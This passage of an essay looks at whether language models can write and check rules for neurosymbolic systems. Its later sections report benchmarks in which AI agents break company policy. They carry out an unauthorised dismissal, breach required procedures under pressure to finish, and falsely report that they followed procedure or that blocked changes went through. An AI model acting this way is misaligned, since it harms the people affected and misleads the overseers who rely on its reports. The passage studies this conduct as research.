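Nothing equivalent exists for rules about refunds or infections. A company can write test cases, but like MYCIN's, they cover only the situations somebody thought of. The engine was also never the expensive part of an expert system.

### How good the drafts are

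Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, tested a language model on a simple policy sentence, "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." The model wrote a rule, a program checked it on six cases hidden from the model, and the model could then correct it. All five runs ended with a rule that passed every case, three at the first attempt and two after one repair of a punctuation error. In a further test on such errors, the model fixed its draft at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the program reported only the missing symbol, and in all 10 when the message explained the repair.

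Mechanical mistakes therefore take little effort to remove. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a system for writing access rules, notes that models may also invent people, resources or attributes. A program can catch these by comparing each rule with a list of those that exist. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rule that is well formed and passes every case but is wrong in a situation that no case covers. If the model had written "500 francs or more", for example, only a case of exactly 500 francs would have exposed the mistake.

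Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, ran a larger test on UniProt, a public database of proteins. Seven language models answered questions by writing database queries, and a checker flagged any query that conflicted with an ontology. In an illustration with cities instead of proteins, a user asks when Dublin was founded and the model looks up Dublin's date of birth. The checker flags the query because the ontology states that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person. If the user asks who founded Dublin and the model looks up people born there, the checker passes the query because its types are consistent with the ontology.

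Researchers compared the UniProt ontology that specialists wrote with one that a program derived from the data and several that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from a summary of the data. Each of Claude's drafts cost less than a dollar.

| Source of the ontology | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UniProt's specialists | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Program that summarised the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
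| Claude, draft 1 | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude, draft 2 | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude, draft 3 | 43.4% | 24.3% |
| Claude, three drafts with names hidden | 5.0% | 1.8% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the database's names with meaningless ones so that Claude could not simply recall the published ontology. The resulting drafts raised far fewer false alarms than the specialists' version but also caught fewer errors. The specialists' version did badly partly because it did not match its own database. For example, it declared one property to be a decimal number, although all 139 stored values were whole numbers. Hand-written knowledge is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a machine's.

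The drafts also varied a great deal. Claude wrote the first three from the same summary, yet the third flagged about a quarter of all correct answers. Ontologies written by two open models flagged around 60 per cent of correct test queries, against 10 per cent for Claude's. Orzechowski and colleagues could tell the good drafts from the bad ones because they knew the right answer to every question, but they point out that people using such a system normally don't.

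### What it costs to check them

Handschuh and colleagues conclude that when a model is the author, "writing becomes cheap and checking becomes the bottleneck". *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026), on biomedical ontologies, likewise calls evaluation the main challenge, because the usual scores measure how closely a draft resembles a reference text, not whether it fits the rest of the ontology. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that its machine-written policy rules came close to human-written ones, but warns that models can produce plausible rules that are wrong.

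If a model drafts 1,000 rules from a company's handbook and a reviewer needs five minutes to compare each one with the text, the review takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks. That is a small fraction of what Digital spent on a rule base of this size. But a reviewer who reads rules one at a time will not notice a rule that the model failed to draft, and may miss two that conflict, as in Ryanair's refund policy.

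Software can reduce how much people have to review. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, automatic checks sent 75 sentences, or 10.5 per cent, to a person. One check had a language model judge whether the sentence stated the extracted rule. It could not catch the most common error, in which the model extracting the rules recorded a permission as a statement that one thing belonged to another, leaving no rule to judge. A simple hand-written check for this error flagged 11 sentences, 10 of them correctly. How much work the checks save depends on how many errors remain in the sentences not sent to a person, and people also had to write the check for the most common error.

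Language models are less promising when they do the whole review. Handschuh and colleagues planted one fault in each of several rule sets. An ordinary program that analysed the rules found every structural fault, whatever the size of the set. Language models reviewed sets written as code or as instructions. When a set had 64 rules and one of them could never apply, they found that rule in only two or three sets out of ten.

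Human reviewers do not always agree. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), two experts reviewed the same eight draft rules for a software-optimisation task. Each accepted six, but one rewrote two and the other set two aside as uncertain. Both rule sets performed equally well, but such a disagreement would matter if the rules decided who gets a loan.

Some evidence also suggests that models can be more reliable than the people checking them. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) reports 16 cases in which a model and human annotators disagreed about whether a concept was required. Reviewers found the model right every time, but it had given written reasons for its answers, which may have swayed them. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), based on an expert review of 429 machine-written links,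 warns that a scientifically plausible justification does not guarantee that a link is valid. The 2025 review also covered only disagreements, so it could not reveal errors that the model and the annotators shared.

So the work moves from writing rules to checking them, and probably shrinks a good deal. How much depends on whether a company can safely leave most of the drafts unread, which none of these studies measured over years of changes.

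### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Language models that read documents speed up the writing of rules, but they do not recover what experts could never put into words. Some of what the experts left out is in print, though. Medical textbooks, for example, explain MYCIN's tetracycline rule and the need for fluids in cholera. A model trained on such books could supply many of the missing exceptions, which Lenat had hoped to get from Cyc.

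Knowledge specific to one workplace is the harder case. McDermott would not have learned from any manual that Digital's plants needed each incomplete order configured twice. A shop may have no record of which late returns its assistants quietly accept.

Models can also help to draw this out. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system for working out how a business process runs. An expert explains the process in ordinary language, a model turns the explanation into rules, and a program calculates how well the firm's records support each rule. The expert then selects the rules to keep, and can revise an explanation that the records contradict. This improves on the interviews of the 1980s, when a gap between what experts said and what they did showed up only if somebody tried the right case. The system still needs an expert with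 time to spare, and it can check rules only against what the firm has recorded.

People who design neurosymbolic systems do not regard the problem as solved. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, published in November 2026, three months after King's paper, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti propose a general design for such systems. They call the need for extensive domain knowledge a major "barrier to entry" for real-world use, because the knowledge is costly to acquire and has to be updated continuously. Their design includes a component that extracts knowledge automatically, but they say that building one that delivers it in the right form is still a challenge. The two papers are compatible if King is right about scientific papers and Scaraggi and colleagues are right about factories and hospitals, where more of the knowledge is local.

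### Sutton's bitter lesson

The other argument against repeating history is that better models will make hand-built layers unnecessary. Richard Sutton made the general argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back, and that general methods able to use more computing power eventually overtook them. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He urged researchers to rely on search and learning, the two methods he identified as continuing to improve with more computation.

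Cyc fits the pattern well, since language models learned to interpret pronouns without its store of common sense. Newer evidence also supports Sutton's view. In the UniProt experiment, a language model that read each question, query and answer caught more wrong answers than either the specialists' ontology or the one derived from the data. But when the answering models acted on its objections, they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

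Handschuh and colleagues investigated when a rule layer becomes worth adding. They wrote artificial interview protocols with 4 to 96 questions and compared a model that applied the rules itself with a system that used a rule engine to apply them.

| Questions in the protocol | Model alone, correct runs out of 60 |
|---|---|
| up to 48 | at least 58 |
| 64 | 39 |
| 96 | 31 |

The version with a rule engine was right in all 770 of its runs, but for short protocols the difference between it and the model alone was too small to measure. On an easy review of five documents, the model alone was also always right, at less than half the cost. Because the researchers built the rule engine, the results that show no advantage for it are stronger evidence than its perfect score. A stronger model would probably move the break-even point beyond 64 questions, as Sutton would expect.

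Neurosymbolic researchers accept part of his criticism. In *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues describe purely symbolic systems as "often brittle", which is why they want to combine them with networks that learn.

A refund policy also differs from the knowledge in Sutton's examples. Chess programmers wrote down their beliefs about good play, and a program with enough computing power could discover better ones. A shop's 30-day limit is a decision, and more computation can't reveal that the shop chose 30 days rather than 45, so somebody has to tell the model. The remaining question is whether a written policy is enough or the shop also needs a program to enforce the rule.

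### How often models break written policies

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) contains 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A run passed only if it met every criterion for its task, about 13 on average, covering both what the handbook required and what it forbade. In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, using Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2 per cent of its runs. Most configurations of the strongest models passed less than a quarter.

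These figures understate how well the models follow single rules. If the criteria were independent, a pass rate of 36 per cent would require about 92 per cent success on each. Also, many failures were omissions rather than forbidden acts. The leading score had been about 22 per cent in June, so newer models have probably improved again.

The individual failures are more informative. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them ordered an immediate dismissal by email, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run the researchers examined. In one of these runs, it had searched for the required authorisation and found none. Another handbook forbade sending an insurer laboratory results more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent a request based on results that were one day too old, without opening the file, and then reported that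 it had followed the procedure strictly.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents, meaning models that work through a task on their own, broke a rule when they could not finish the job otherwise. A finance procedure might require two signatures before a payment, while the payment software showed that one was missing. Across 12 open models, agents broke rules found in internal documents in 32.2 per cent of runs, and in 43.6 per cent when the software also pressed them to finish. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the rates were 4.7 per cent without that pressure and 8.5 per cent with it.

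The agents rarely broke the rule out of ignorance. Of the violations involving documents, 98.3 per cent came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, and in most of the cases sampled, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Models differed widely, though. Under pressure to finish, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 89.7 per cent of runs, while GLM 5.3 broke it in two of 194 runs (1 per cent). So training can make a model much more obedient, which supports Sutton. Every scenario was designed to tempt the agent into a violation, so these rates are little evidence of how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

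*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models also misbehave, though it counted other violations besides broken policies. The researchers ran 19 models in a simulated company that their employer sells as a product. Of the runs that produced an answer, 40 per cent contained a violation. For the four best models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 22 to 24 per cent. The most common violation was a false statement, such as telling a customer that a blocked change had gone through. A rule layer would not stop all of these violations. Sixteen of the models relied on planted chat messages about a support ticket over the ticket's own record, and a checker that took its facts from the chat would have been wrong too.

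### Guarantees and averages

Defenders of logical layers reply to Sutton that high average accuracy does not guarantee that a system will follow a rule every time. A chatbot that follows the refund policy in 99.9 per cent of 10,000 conversations a day still breaks it in ten of them, and the shop does not know which ten. Customers who discover a wording that gets around the policy will also use it again.

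This reply is strongest when the facts come from a database. The payment software in Lee and colleagues' example already records the signatures, so a rule that refuses payment without two signatures would stop every such violation, whichever model was used. The reply is much weaker when a model has to extract the facts from a conversation. Amazon's checker approved some wrong answers in the company's own evaluation, and a model that broke policy once in a thousand conversations might well do better without it.

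Another reply to Sutton is that solvers and proof checkers are general methods. The same solver can search for counterexamples to a refund decision, a timetable or a circuit design, and search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. His argument therefore counts against the hand-written content of a knowledge layer, not against the program that applies it. AlphaProof combined learning with a proof checker, and nobody had to write down how to solve Olympiad problems. For a company policy, the equivalent would be to have models write and update the rules, which would bring back the work of checking them.

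Companies can also use a second model as the check. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes one that reads the conversation and the written policy before the first model acts. Some rules depend on what people said, such as whether a customer confirmed a booking, so a program that sees only the booking details cannot apply them. PolicyGuard caught most violations while blocking about half as many actions as such programs. It offers no guarantee, but nobody has to translate the policy into formal rules.

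Panavas and colleagues instead recommend enforcing the most important rules with programs outside the model. In one of their own tasks, a university's 41-page personnel handbook explained how to schedule exit interviews, but its author had since changed the procedure in an email. The agent's instructions were to follow the email wherever the two conflicted. A program built from the handbook would have enforced the old procedure until somebody noticed the email and updated the rule.
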